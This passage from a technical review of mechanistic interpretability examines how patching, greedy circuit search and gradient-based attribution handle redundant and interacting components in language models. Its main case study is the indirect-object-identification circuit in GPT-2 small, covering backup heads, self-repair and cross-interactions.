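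As Mueller says, the case is an anecdote, with one target feature and hand-assigned labels. It also isn't a clean example of non-transitivity, because both circuits include only features whose estimated effect passed a cut-off. The upstream features may therefore have had small effects on the prediction rather than none. The two metrics are also in different units, so the same numerical cut-off isn't equally strict for both. The case does show that a circuit built around the output can leave out most of what explains one of its own nodes.

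### Two objections and a concession

Testing components one at a time keeps the search manageable, but Mueller argues that the components it misses may not be random. If models encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others, single-component methods will consistently overlook the more redundant kinds, and the resulting account of the model will be biased as well as incomplete.

Another reply is that the examples of the rocks and the hiker are all-or-nothing, whereas networks are continuous and partial causes get partial scores. Mueller grants that this helps, but notes that effects can still shrink along a chain and components with overlapping effects can still have small individual scores. Researchers also usually apply a cut-off, which turns the continuous scores into a yes-or-no list. In the earlier softmax example, a cut-off of 0.2 would discard both S-inhibition heads,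 although noising them together lowered the name mover's attention weight by 0.48.

Mueller doesn't conclude that interpretability needs a different theory of causation. Most alternatives appeal to people who can't run counterfactual experiments, but researchers can run these experiments on neural networks.

Preemption was well documented in language models by 2024, but the paper concedes that simultaneous overdetermination "has not yet been attested in large language models". Mueller thought that when several components push in the same direction, their effects would often add, so each component would be detectable.

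Later papers have mostly strengthened the evidence for preemption. Gong and colleagues found that removing the IOI name movers and their backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. They also found that, in eight models outside the GPT-2 family, circuits improved more when they added components that become important after an ablation than when they added random components.

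There is less evidence for simultaneous overdetermination than some descriptions suggest, partly because people use the word in different senses. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats overdetermination as the main difficulty for causal methods, but in its example, ablation fails because later components compensate for the ablated one, which Mueller would call preemption. *Representation in large language models* (2025), a philosophical paper, equates overdetermination with redundancy and calls it ubiquitous in neural networks, though manageable. If many small contributions add, we would also expect redundancy in the loose sense that a model still works after losing some of its parts.

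*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) separates the two possibilities in models that read both images and text, using cases where an image conflicts with what the model already knows. In Qwen-VL 7B, ablating 21 heads together changed the answer on many examples, but on 85.5% of those examples, ablating any single head did not. Ablating individual heads still moved the logit margin by 0.2 to 1.7, so each head made a real contribution that was too small to change the answer alone. In PaliGemma 3B, the figure was only 35.3%, and one head accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect. The apparent redundancy came largely from measuring only whether the answer changed, much as Mueller had predicted.

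*Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) likewise found that ablating one head rarely made a significant difference, and ablated many heads at once. This result doesn't show whether the heads are interchangeable or each contribute a little. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) comes closer to true overdetermination. Removing a single unit changed the model's prediction error by less than 0.001 nats, while removing a whole block raised it by more than the sum of the single-unit effects. But that model has logical units built into its architecture, so the result may not apply to ordinary transformers. In June 2026, Vaidvanathan and colleagues, including Mueller, still said only that overdetermination and preemption "seem likely to be frequent".

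### Why patching in both directions helps

The simplest remedy is to patch in both directions, because noising reveals the inputs of an AND receiver and denoising reveals those of an OR receiver. Heimersheim and Nanda attribute the difference to the input that isn't patched. When one input is noised, the other keeps its clean value, which is enough to sustain an OR, whereas when one input is denoised, the other keeps its corrupted value, which is enough to block an AND. They suggest that in real transformers an AND can arise when a later head depends on an earlier one, and an OR when parallel heads can replace each other.

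In the "Nobel Peace" example, a neuron needs both words to promote "Prize". Noising one component at a time identifies the neuron, both word embeddings and the head that carries information about "Nobel" to the neuron. Denoising one component at a time identifies only the neuron. Denoising two paths together, from "Nobel" to the head and from "Peace" to the neuron, also restores the behaviour, because the link from head to neuron then recovers by itself. Noising everything outside the circuit preserves the behaviour only if three paths stay clean, those two and the link from head to neuron. Successful denoising therefore identifies a cross-section of the circuit, which may be much less than the whole.

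Mueller recommends a more general version that doesn't require matched prompts. This version removes a component when the component is active, injects it when it is inactive, and keeps it if either intervention changes the output. It would find both rock-throwers, but it would still miss some causes. For example, the five identical voters from the discussion of path patching decide the output by majority. Noising one leaves four votes, which is still a majority, and denoising one gives a single vote, which is too few. Every voter scores zero in both directions, although together they determine the output completely. Finding them requires changing several at once.

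### Sorting the edges of GPT-2 small

Chen and colleagues turned the asymmetry into a way of labelling edges. They find one circuit by noising and another by denoising, and compare the two:

- edges only in the noising circuit are AND edges
- edges only in the denoising circuit are OR edges
- edges in both are ADDER edges

To check the labels, they took GPT-2 small on the IOI task, removed one or two edges with the same label from the same receiver, and repeated this 30 times per receiver. They measured the effects by KL divergence, which is a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Their detailed figures give the receiver's remaining effect on the output:

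| Edges kept | AND | OR | ADDER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.65 |
| Only the first | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| Only the second | 0.04 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| Neither | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Losing one AND edge removes over 90% of the effect, compared with about 4% for an OR edge and about half for an ADDER edge. These results are close to what idealised gates would give.

The OR column also bears on Mueller's concession. Removing an edge changes only what the receiver reads from one sender, so the other sender's output stays the same. If the effect survives, the receiver must already have been getting enough input from the other sender to produce it. This is simultaneous overdetermination rather than preemption. The OR column may be the best evidence for it in an ordinary language model, although GPT-2 small is far from large.

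Chen and colleagues then use the gates to explain what different search methods find. Greedy search tests edges one at a time and permanently removes those that seem unimportant. Linear estimation uses gradients to approximate each edge's effect while all the others stay in place. Differentiable masking uses optimisation to select which edges to keep. The table gives their assessment of how many edges of each type each method recovers, and whether the resulting circuit is faithful and complete.

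| Direction | Method | AND | OR | ADDER | Faithful | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noising | Greedy search | all | some | all | yes | no |
| Noising | Linear estimation | all | none | all | no | no |
| Noising | Differentiable masks | all | some | all | yes | no |
| Denoising | Greedy search | some | all | all | no | yes |
| Denoising | Linear estimation | none | all | all | no | no |
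| Denoising | Differentiable masks | some | all | all | no | yes |

Greedy search finds one edge of an OR gate because the edges it removes stay removed. Removing the first edge has no effect, so the search leaves it out. The second edge is then the only one left, so removing it has a large effect and the search keeps it. Which edge survives depends on the order of the search. Differentiable masks also tend to keep one edge, because removing both would make the circuit unfaithful, while the penalty on circuit size favors removing one. Linear estimation evaluates each edge with the other still active, so it finds neither.

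Chen and colleagues define "complete" differently from Wang and colleagues. To test completeness, Chen and colleagues remove the circuit from the model and measure how badly the rest performs. By this standard, a minimal complete circuit needs every OR and ADDER edge but only one edge from each AND gate, because removing one edge breaks the gate. A minimal faithful circuit needs every AND and ADDER edge but only one from each OR gate. A search for small, faithful circuits will therefore discard substitute edges even when it works perfectly.

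The recovery table comes from reasoning about ideal gates, and Chen and colleagues confirmed it in a one-layer toy transformer with two heads. Real gates only approximate ideal ones. An OR gate that doesn't fully saturate gives each edge a small score, so linear estimation could find the gate if the cut-off were low enough.

### How much the labels can bear

The labels depend on the cut-offs, so an edge's label can change even when the model does not. For example, an edge with a noising effect of 0.3 and a denoising effect of 0.2 is an AND edge if the cut-off is 0.25 in both directions, an ADDER edge if it is 0.15, and in neither circuit if it is 0.35.

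Chen and colleagues recognise part of this problem. If the noising circuit is much larger than the denoising one, many ADDER edges are labelled AND. To avoid this, they keep the two circuits about the same size. But the number of AND edges minus the number of OR edges always equals the size of the noising circuit minus the size of the denoising circuit, because the shared edges cancel. If the circuits were exactly the same size, AND and OR edges would be equally common in every model and on every task. The counts are therefore weak evidence of how common each kind of interaction is.

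The removal test is also not fully independent of the sorting. An edge gets the OR label partly because noising it alone did little, so removing one OR edge should also do little. Comparing this with removing two edges is more informative. But when setting up the sorting, Chen and colleagues justified the equal sizes with a misalignment score that rewards the same pattern the test checks for, in which removing a second AND edge adds little to removing the first.

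KL divergence also complicates the ADDER label because, for small changes, it grows roughly with the square of the change in the logits. If two edges have equal effects that add in the logits, removing both produces about four times the divergence of removing one. Effects that add in KL divergence therefore need not add in the logits, where most claims about additivity apply.

Comparing the labels with the head groups that Wang and colleagues identified by hand gives better support, because the sorting did not use those groups. Chen and colleagues report that AND gates usually join heads with different functions, such as the duplicate-token and previous-token heads that feed an induction head. OR gates nearly always join edges from heads with the same function, such as several induction heads that feed one S-inhibition head. They present this as a pattern in the circuit diagrams rather than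 as a count, but one would expect it if the labels captured something real.

Some relationships don't fit the AND, OR or ADDER labels. In all three gates, switching on another input never lowers the output. But Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that head 11.2, which Wang and colleagues had classed as a backup name mover, lowers the logit difference by 0.36 in the intact model and raises it by 0.24 once the name movers are removed. None of the three gates alone can produce this change of sign.

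Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme cannot handle XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They argue that the three labels are still enough because they cover every edge in the two circuits. This coverage follows from the definitions, since every such edge is in the first circuit only, the second only or both. An XOR receiver, like the XNOR receiver described earlier, responds to a change in either input alone but not to a change in both. When edges are judged by the size of the response to each single change, the XOR receiver's edges are in both circuits and get the ADDER label.

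Mislabelled edges matter more when other methods build on the labels. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) apply the scheme to two much larger models, Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B. They translate the labelled circuits for two tasks into logical clauses and use a solver to find the smallest set of clauses that conflict. They don't test whether the labels are right in these models, and an XOR edge labelled ADDER would give the solver the wrong clause.

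## How large are the interactions in the indirect object identification circuit?

Researchers have removed heads from the IOI circuit one at a time, in pairs and in whole groups, so it is one of the few circuits whose interactions we can state in logits. Several of these interactions are as large as the heads' own effects.

### From backup heads to self-repair

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads by knocking out all three name movers at once, which to their surprise lowered the logit difference by only 5%. They labelled as backups the eight heads that then had the most direct influence on the output. Four of these behave like name movers, two copy both names equally, one mainly copies the first "John", and one copies the second. Wang and colleagues guessed that the redundancy came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it doesn't come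 to rely on any one of them.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same behaviour in a model trained without dropout. They gave factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner plays, to a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They removed one whole attention layer at a time by replacing its output with outputs from 15 other prompts. They then compared how much each layer's output adds directly to the logit of the model's preferred token with how far that logit falls when the layer is removed. For most layers and prompts, the logit fell by less than the layer's direct contribution, even though removing a layer can also break later layers that rely on it.

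"The Hydra Effect" gives examples in which removing one attention layer made a single later attention layer contribute more, while the others hardly changed. The effect is named after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off, although the model replaces only part of the lost contribution. Late MLP layers normally lower the preferred token's logit, and they lowered it less once the removed attention layer was no longer raising it.

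Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked at single heads and ordinary text. They tested every head in Pythia-1B on a million tokens of its training data, and defined

self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the right token's logit but replacing its output lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Many later-layer heads across several model families showed self-repair on the 2% of tokens where each had its largest direct effects. The repair was incomplete on average and erratic from token to token. On some tokens it exceeded the loss, so the model did better without the head.

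Even heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B showed self-repair, although no attention head or MLP layer comes after them. The only thing left to do the repairing is the final normalisation. If S and S′ are its divisors before and after the ablation, then

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Removing a head usually reduces the norm of the residual stream, so normalisation divides by a smaller number and scales up whatever remains. Suppose the original logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and the ratio of the old divisor to the new one, S/S′, is 1.02. Rescaling the original logit adds 0.30, and removing the head's rescaled contribution subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation may account for 30% of self-repair. They attribute another part to small sets of MLP neurons that normally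 erase what earlier components wrote.

Researchers measure self-repair with a single ablation, which shows that something compensated but not which heads depend on each other. Identifying those dependencies requires ablating heads together.

### The terms in a joint effect

In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan and colleagues give an exact expansion for the noising effect of a whole set. For two components, it is the sum of the separate effects plus their interaction, as before. Write E for a noising effect and I for an interaction. For three components,

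E(A, B and C) = E(A) + E(B) + E(C) + I(A, B) + I(A, C) + I(B, C) + I(A, B, C)

In general, the joint effect is the sum of the single effects plus one interaction for every subset with two or more members. The interaction of a subset T is

I(T) = sum over all R ⊆ T of (−1)^(|T| − |R|) × E(R)

which is whatever remains of T's joint effect after subtracting everything that its smaller subsets account for. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call these terms cross-interactions, because each single noising effect already contains another interaction, the one between the component and its bypass.

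The higher-order terms matter when several heads can substitute for each other. Suppose any one of three heads is enough to produce the answer. Removing one or two of them has no effect, and removing all three has an effect of 1. Every individual effect and every pairwise interaction is therefore zero, and I(A, B, C) is 1, so a researcher who tested every pair would detect no effect.

The expansion for n components has 2ⁿ − 1 terms. The 26 heads of the IOI circuit have 26 single effects, 325 pairwise terms and about 67 million higher-order terms. For all 144 heads in GPT-2 small, the total is about 2 × 10⁴³. The expansion doesn't save any work, because finding every term takes as many knockouts as there are terms. Treating each group of heads as a single component reduces the number of terms, and two groups have only three.

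### The circuit and the other 118 heads

Vaidyanathan and colleagues did this with the circuit and everything outside it. They patched each group with values from ABC prompts, which contain three unrelated names, and averaged over 1,000 pairs of prompts:

| Heads patched | Drop in logit difference |
|---|---|
| The 26 heads of the circuit | 4.75 |
| The 118 heads outside it | 1.44 |
| All 144 heads | 3.68 |

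Adding the first two rows predicts a drop of 6.19, but the actual drop is 3.68. The cross-interaction between the groups is −2.52 (the rounded figures give −2.51). Patching every head causes a smaller drop than patching the circuit alone, and this was true for 860 of the 1,000 pairs.

When every head carries its corrupted value, the last position receives nothing from the clean prompt except its own token, which is the same in both prompts, so the model's output matches its output on the ABC prompt. That prompt mentions neither "Mary" nor "John", so on average the model should favour neither. The drop of 3.68 must therefore be roughly the intact model's whole logit difference. Patching only the circuit lowers the logit difference by about 1.07 more than that, which leaves the model favouring "John".

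The outside heads push it there. Patching them lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact, but raises it by 1.08 when the circuit is already patched. The cross-interaction is the difference between these two effects. Vaidyanathan and colleagues don't identify the heads responsible or explain the reversal. One plausible reason is that the outside heads still process a prompt in which "John" appears twice. Without the circuit's signal suppressing the repeated name, any head that copies names roughly in proportion to how often they occur would favour the wrong name.

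Inside the circuit, the sum of the single effects is closer to the joint effect. The 26 single noising effects add up to 5.66 and the joint effect is 4.75, so the 67 million cross-interactions add up to −0.91. This total is small because it consists of large positive and negative parts that mostly cancel.

### What the single-head scores hide

The heads' own scores, from the same prompts, show some of those parts. Here are ten of the 26, with each head's rank among all 144:

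| Head | Group | Denoising effect | Interaction | Noising effect | Denoising rank | Noising rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | name mover | +2.575 | −2.281 | +0.294 | 1 | 12 |
| 9.6 | name mover | +1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
| 10.0 | name mover | +0.821 | −0.443 | +0.378 | 3 | 10 |
| 10.10 | backup name mover | +0.481 | −0.368 | +0.113 | 4 | 20 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | +1.236 | +1.214 | 133 | 1 |
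| 5.5 | induction | +0.020 | +1.062 | +1.082 | 19 | 2 |
| 3.0 | duplicate-token | 0.000 | +0.544 | +0.544 | 63 | 5 |
| 4.11 | previous-token | +0.001 | +0.451 | +0.451 | 62 | 7 |
| 11.10 | negative name mover | −0.849 | +0.021 | −0.828 | 143 | 143 |
| 10.7 | negative name mover | −1.614 | +0.365 | −1.249 | 144 | 144 |

Restoring head 9.9 alone in a corrupted run recovers 70% of the total effect of 3.68, while corrupting it alone in a clean run removes 8%. Head 9.6 has the second-largest denoising effect in the model, yet corrupting it improves the logit difference by almost half a logit. A researcher who kept only the heads with large positive noising effects would discard it.

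The previous-token, duplicate-token and induction heads show the opposite pattern. Their denoising effects are close to zero, so nearly all of their effect appears as interaction. This is largely due to the choice of corrupted prompt. These heads help the name movers attend to "Mary" rather than "John", but an ABC prompt contains no "Mary" to attend to and no repeated name to detect, so a restored signal has nothing to act on.

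Each ranking therefore places a different part of the circuit too low. The top 26 heads by noising effect include all nine previous-token, duplicate-token and induction heads, but the four backups that resemble name movers rank 15–128, compared with 4–12 by denoising effect. The top 26 by denoising effect include those backups but only one of the other nine heads, 5.5, in 19th place. Changing the corruption doesn't keep both groups in the top 26. When the corrupted prompt only swaps the two names, noising also leaves out all four induction heads.

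These are averages over very different prompts. For 22 of the 26 heads, the standard deviation of the denoising effect across prompts is larger than the magnitude of its mean, so a head's typical pattern may not hold for a particular sentence.

The negative name movers lower the logit difference under either kind of patching, but the size of their effect depends on other heads. Without S-inhibition head 8.6, the noising effect of 10.7 shrinks from −1.25 to −0.62 and that of 11.10 from −0.83 to −0.41. Without the three name movers, the effect of 10.7 changes sign to +0.27, a swing of 1.52 logits. This could explain the odd score of 9.6, because corrupting a name mover may also stop a later head from working against it.

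Measuring interactions between pairs of heads distinguishes relationships that the single-head interaction does not. The induction heads and the negative name movers both have positive interactions with their bypass, but when Vaidyanathan and colleagues paired each group with the S-inhibition heads, the cross-interactions had opposite signs. All 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head with a previous-token, duplicate-token or induction head had negative interactions, down to −0.503 for heads 8.6 and 5.5. All eight pairs of an S-inhibition head with a negative name mover had positive interactions, up to +0.630.

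They read the 36 negative values as serial dependence, the AND pattern described by Heimersheim and Nanda. The dependence is real, but a negative value doesn't establish that a nonlinear step joins the two heads. If B copies A and the output copies B, then corrupting A, B or both lowers the output by 1 in each case. The cross-interaction is −1 even though every step is linear, because the same signal is counted twice. A linear backup can also produce a positive value if it writes less when the main component writes more. The link between interaction and curvature holds for a component and its bypass, which run in parallel, but not for two components when one feeds the other.

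### Which heads replace the name movers?

In July 2026, Gong and colleagues measured the joint effects of the name movers and their backups by setting the heads' outputs to zero. The intact model's logit difference on their prompts was 2.57.

| Heads removed | Sum of single effects | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

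Within each group, the joint effect is slightly smaller than the sum of the individual effects. The excess comes entirely from the interaction between the groups, which is 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = 0.72.

Gong and colleagues report, without giving figures, that random sets of the same size were approximately additive. This rules out a disproportionate effect from removing just any eleven heads. It is a weak test, though, because most heads do little on this task, and additivity among small effects is little evidence of additivity among large ones.

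The usual account is that the name movers' removal costs so little because the backups take over. Gong and colleagues' own measurements suggest that this is about half of it. They calculated how much each group of heads writes directly towards "Mary" and away from "John":

| Heads | Intact model | Name movers removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | +2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| 8 backups | +0.57 | +1.68 | +1.11 |
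| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 | +1.17 |

The other 133 heads, which include the negative name movers, compensate for slightly more of the loss than the backups do. A second experiment gave a similar result. After removing the name movers, Gong and colleagues held the eight backups at their outputs from the intact model so that they couldn't react, and the logit difference fell by a further 0.57. Holding eight other heads, none of them a documented backup, lowered it by 1.36. Removing all eleven name movers and backups still leaves a logit difference of 1.27, half the original.

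Vaidyanathan and colleagues had reported a month earlier that most of the backups resembling name movers barely interact with the name movers at all. This looks like a contradiction. Their figures for each backup are:

| Backup head | Behaviour | Noising effect | Change once the name movers are corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.10 | like a name mover | +0.113 | −0.015 |
| 10.6 | like a name mover | +0.177 | +0.097 |
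| 10.1 | like a name mover | +0.110 | +0.017 |
| 9.0 | like a name mover | −0.024 | +0.009 |
| 10.2 | copies both names | +0.052 | +0.260 |
| 11.9 | copies both names | +0.045 | +0.066 |
| 9.7 | follows the second "John" | +0.336 | +0.028 |
| 11.2 | prefers the first "John" | −0.359 | +0.596 |

Three of the first four change by at most 0.02. But the last column adds up to 1.06, and 0.95 of that comes from the four heads that do not resemble name movers. Head 11.2 contributes the most, going from hurting to helping. So both papers find that the backups as a group matter more once the name movers are gone. The 1.06 isn't directly comparable with 0.72, because it leaves out every term that involves two or more backups. But the June figures do contradict the idea that the replacements are dormant copies of the heads they replace.

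This is less surprising given how Wang and colleagues chose the backup heads. They picked the heads with the most direct influence after the knockout, not those whose influence had grown the most. A head such as 10.10, which contributes about the same amount before and after, could therefore qualify.

The two papers also removed heads differently, which could in principle account for some of the disagreement. Gong and colleagues used zeros, while Vaidyanathan and colleagues used values from ABC prompts. Zeros disturb normalisation more. For one head in Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda found that the normalisation divisor shrank on every token they examined under zero ablation, on 99% under mean ablation and on 91% when the replacement came from another text. For another head, zero ablation could raise the right token's logit even when the head had contributed positively to it.

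Group totals seem to depend on the set-up. Under zero ablation, the name movers and the backups had nearly equal effects. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched whole groups with values from another prompt in *Slaying the Hydra*, the noising effect was 0.14 for the name movers and 0.74 for the backups. When they held heads downstream of each group at their clean values, averaging over different choices of heads to hold, the name movers had the larger effect, at 1.16 compared with 0.60 for the backups.

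Other evidence suggests that the kind of ablation is not the main explanation. Gong and colleagues' procedure ranks heads by how much their effect on the model's output grows when the name movers are ablated. It identified the documented backups about equally well whether the name movers' outputs were replaced with zeros, means, random values or outputs from other prompts. When they froze the normalisation statistics, the backups kept 81% of that growth. But they measured growth over the model's whole output distribution, and less than 1% of each backup's effect, measured as squared size, lay along the difference between the two names. A head's effect can therefore grow a lot by their measure while hardly growing in logit difference.

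Neither paper repeated its joint knockouts with the other's method, so this evidence doesn't settle how much of the 0.72 depends on the choice of ablation. Removing the same eleven heads on the same prompts, once with zeros and once with ABC values, would measure this.

### How far the results extend beyond one circuit

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* reports similar interactions in GPT-2 small on the Greater-Than task, where the model must complete a year with a later one. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated the early MLP layers by replacing their outputs with averages. Ablating MLP 1 alone reduced performance by 0.374 and MLP 2 alone by 0.517, but ablating both reduced it by 1.107, about 24% more than the sum, because each layer partly compensates for the loss of the other. MLP 0 had a negative cross-interaction with each of the next three layers, as expected if they build on its output.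 Using values from a corrupted prompt instead of averages changed the figures only slightly and none of their signs. No one had noticed the overlap between MLP 1 and MLP 2, since the original study of this circuit had not removed combinations of components.

Self-repair clearly isn't limited to one small model, since it also appears in Chinchilla and in the model families that Rushing and Nanda tested. The details are harder to generalize. In a first look at GPT-2 medium, Wang and colleagues again found a small set of heads that directly affect the answer, but some of those heads didn't attend to either name. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that holding downstream heads fixed helped them find task-specific circuits in Qwen3-1.7B, though it somewhat worsened their other measures. The same method made every measure worse in GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B. They suggest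 that Qwen3 may have many backup heads with several functions each, but they did not test this.

Gong and colleagues also tested whether growth after a knockout predicts which heads do the repair. They used four groups of heads in GPT-2 small and three styles of prompt for each. The rank correlation was positive in 11 of the 12 cases but averaged only 0.12.

The IOI circuit is also unusually well organized. Its heads fall into groups with distinct jobs, and the signs of the interactions are largely consistent within each group, so one can read them as backup, dependence or opposition. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan and colleagues warn against assuming this elsewhere. When a function is spread across many components, an interaction mixes several relationships and its sign may not mean much. Researchers have documented backup heads by hand only for this circuit, so in larger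 models they can measure how far effects fail to add, but have no independent list of backups to check their interpretation against.

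## What further assumptions do automated search, gradient scores and attribution graphs make?

Wang and colleagues needed many rounds of patching and much judgement to trace one circuit in a small model. Automated methods do similar work faster. Some search the graph edge by edge, some estimate every score at once from gradients, and some replace parts of the model with something easier to interpret. They have the same limits as patching one component at a time, and each also makes its own assumptions about what stays fixed, what is linear and which effects can be added.

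### Removing edges one at a time

Automated Circuit Discovery (ACDC), which Arthur Conmy and colleagues introduced in 2023, is a greedy search that works backwards from the output. At each edge it takes three steps:

1. Replace what travels along the edge with its value from the corrupted prompt, and run the model.
2. Compare the output with the output just before this change.
3. If the difference is below a chosen threshold, leave the edge corrupted for the rest of the search. Otherwise, restore its clean value.

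The edges that are still clean at the end form the circuit.

ACDC doesn't linearise anything or add up any scores, because every test is a real run of the model. But each test holds the rest of the graph in whatever state the search has reached, so the order of the tests can decide not only which inputs of an OR-like receiver survive, but also how many. Suppose that

Y = min(A + (B + C)/2, 1)

and that all three inputs are 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. If the search tests A first, removing it changes nothing, because B and C together still supply 1. Both of them are then necessary, and the circuit has two edges. If the search tests B and C first, it removes both and keeps only A. Each circuit reproduces the output exactly.

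ACDC's threshold limits the loss from each removal, but not the total loss. If ten edges each add 0.04 to the logit difference and the threshold is 0.05, ACDC removes all ten, and the logit difference falls by 0.4. A lower threshold would keep these edges, but also many that matter less.

The search is also slow. Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) found in *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition* that ACDC often took hours, even when they searched over whole attention heads.

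### Gradients instead of patches

Attribution patching replaces all those runs with one gradient calculation. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, treats each patch as a small change to a model that is roughly linear nearby. If a and a′ are the clean and corrupted outputs of component A, a first-order Taylor approximation gives

noising effect of A ≈ (a − a′) · ∇Y, with the gradient from the clean run

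denoising effect of A ≈ (a − a′) · ∇Y, with the gradient from the corrupted run

where ∇Y is how fast the output measure changes with each coordinate of A's output. One forward pass on each prompt and one backward pass supply the scores for every component. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 heads, so patching each of them at every position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes. Attribution patching costs about as much as four.

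Edge attribution patching (EAP) does the same for edges. For an edge from u to v, with z and z′ as u's clean and corrupted outputs,

noising effect of the edge ≈ (z − z′) · ∇ᵥY

where ∇ᵥY is the gradient with respect to v's input. That input is a sum, so all the edges into v share one gradient.

Both methods use a linear approximation of everything between the patched value and the output, including attention, MLP layers and normalisation. This approximation works best for small changes, and Nanda found that it worked decently for the outputs of single heads but badly for the whole residual stream.

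Gradient scores always add within a layer, so an attention layer's score is exactly the sum of its heads' scores. Nanda counts this as an advantage because it makes the scores easy to break down. But it follows from the arithmetic of gradients, so it holds whether or not the heads' real effects add. Scores from different layers overlap. For example, the gradient for a head in layer 7 includes the effect that changing it has through the heads in layer 8. Nanda recommends attribution patching for generating hypotheses but considers it badly suited to studying how several components work together.

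### Equal scores for different functions

The OR and AND receivers show how much the choice of gradient matters. As before, A, B and the output are all 0 on the corrupted prompt and 1 on the clean one.

| Scores of A and B | min(A + B, 1) | max(0, A + B − 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient at the clean point | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Gradient at the corrupted point | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Average gradient, both inputs moving | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
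| Average gradient, one input moving and the other clean | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| True total | 1 | 1 |

The clean gradients sum to 0 for one receiver and 2 for the other. In this example, the gradients at the clean and corrupted points equal the exact noising and denoising effects, so a more accurate estimate wouldn't make the effects additive.

The third row uses integrated gradients, a method for scoring a model's inputs that Mukund Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in 2017. It averages the gradient along a straight line from the corrupted point to the clean one. The OR receiver's gradient for each input is 1 until the halfway point, where A and B are both 0.5, and 0 after that because the receiver has saturated. The AND receiver's gradient for each input is 0 in the first half and 1 in the second. The average is 0.5 for both receivers.

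These scores sum to the true total, as integrated gradients do by design, but scores can do this without showing the mechanism. The ADDER receiver also gets 0.5 and 0.5, so three receivers that respond quite differently to losing one input have the same scores.

Hanna and colleagues adapted the idea to edges in a method called EAP-IG. They blend the token embeddings of the two prompts in several proportions, run the model on each blend, and average the gradients:

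score of the edge = (z − z′) · average of ∇ᵥY over the blends

Five blends are enough in practice. An edge that has saturated on the clean prompt gets a score of zero from EAP, but it can get a sizeable score from EAP-IG if it still affects the output on some of the blends. EAP-IG also works with KL divergence from the model's normal output, which plain EAP can't use because the divergence and its gradient are both zero in an unpatched run.

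EAP-IG moves the inputs along a straight line, but the activations inside the model generally follow a curved path. The example with A and B therefore shows the principle but not the exact procedure. In particular, EAP-IG's edge scores need not sum to the total.

### Saturated attention and cancelling routes

Researchers can check a gradient-based shortlist by patching the components on it, so including an unimportant component does little harm. Missing an important one is worse, because it won't be checked. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) traced such misses to two causes and proposed a correction for each, calling the corrected method AtP\*.

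One cause is saturated attention. Suppose a head attends over two positions, and the clean score of the first is 6 higher than that of the second. The first position's attention weight is then 0.998, which hardly responds to small changes in the scores. If a corrupted key makes the first score 2 lower than the second, the weight falls by 0.88, to 0.12. The gradient at the clean scores gives an estimated drop of 0.02.

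AtP\* recalculates the attention weights exactly for each changed query or key, then multiplies the change in the weights by the gradient with respect to them. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two forward passes. On a prompt about Barcelona and Spain in Pythia-12B, this correction accounted for most of the improvement among attention components. AtP\* still treats everything after the attention weights as linear. It also changes each query or key alone, so it leaves out the part of the attention score that appears only when both change.

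The other cause is cancellation. Suppose a component in layer 3 of a 12-layer model adds 1 to the output directly and subtracts 0.9 through layer 8. Its true effect is 0.1. If the gradient overestimates the effect through layer 8 by 10%, the estimate is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, a tenth of the true effect.

The remedy, GradDrop, calculates the score once for each layer, with the gradient through that layer set to zero. In this example, dropping layer 8 gives 1, dropping layer 3 gives 0, and dropping any of the other ten layers gives 0.01. GradDrop adds the absolute values and divides by one less than the number of layers, which gives 1.1/11 = 0.1. This equals the true effect only by coincidence, but the component no longer looks negligible. Because GradDrop uses absolute values, its scores have no sign and need not sum to the total effect.

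Kramár and colleagues also estimate how large an effect AtP\* might have missed. They patch random sets of components and compare the sets that include a given component with those that don't. This check relies on their node additivity assumption, that the effect of patching a set is roughly the sum of its members' effects. If each input enters a set with probability p, the estimate for an input of the OR receiver is p, although its noising effect is 0. For AND, the estimate is 1 − p instead of 1. Kramár and colleagues treat this as a small bias when p is small, but for the OR input the bias is the only sign that the input matters.

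The AtP\* paper recommends plain attribution patching for MLP neurons and the attention correction for heads when studying groups of prompts, and full AtP\* for a single pair of prompts, where cancellation is more of a problem. The methods performed only somewhat worse on a pair of unrelated texts than on carefully matched prompts. These tests measured how well each method ranks components, not whether the estimated effects are the right size.

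### How far off the gradient scores are

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured the sizes. They extend the Taylor approximation by one term:

error of the gradient score = ½ δᵀHδ + smaller terms

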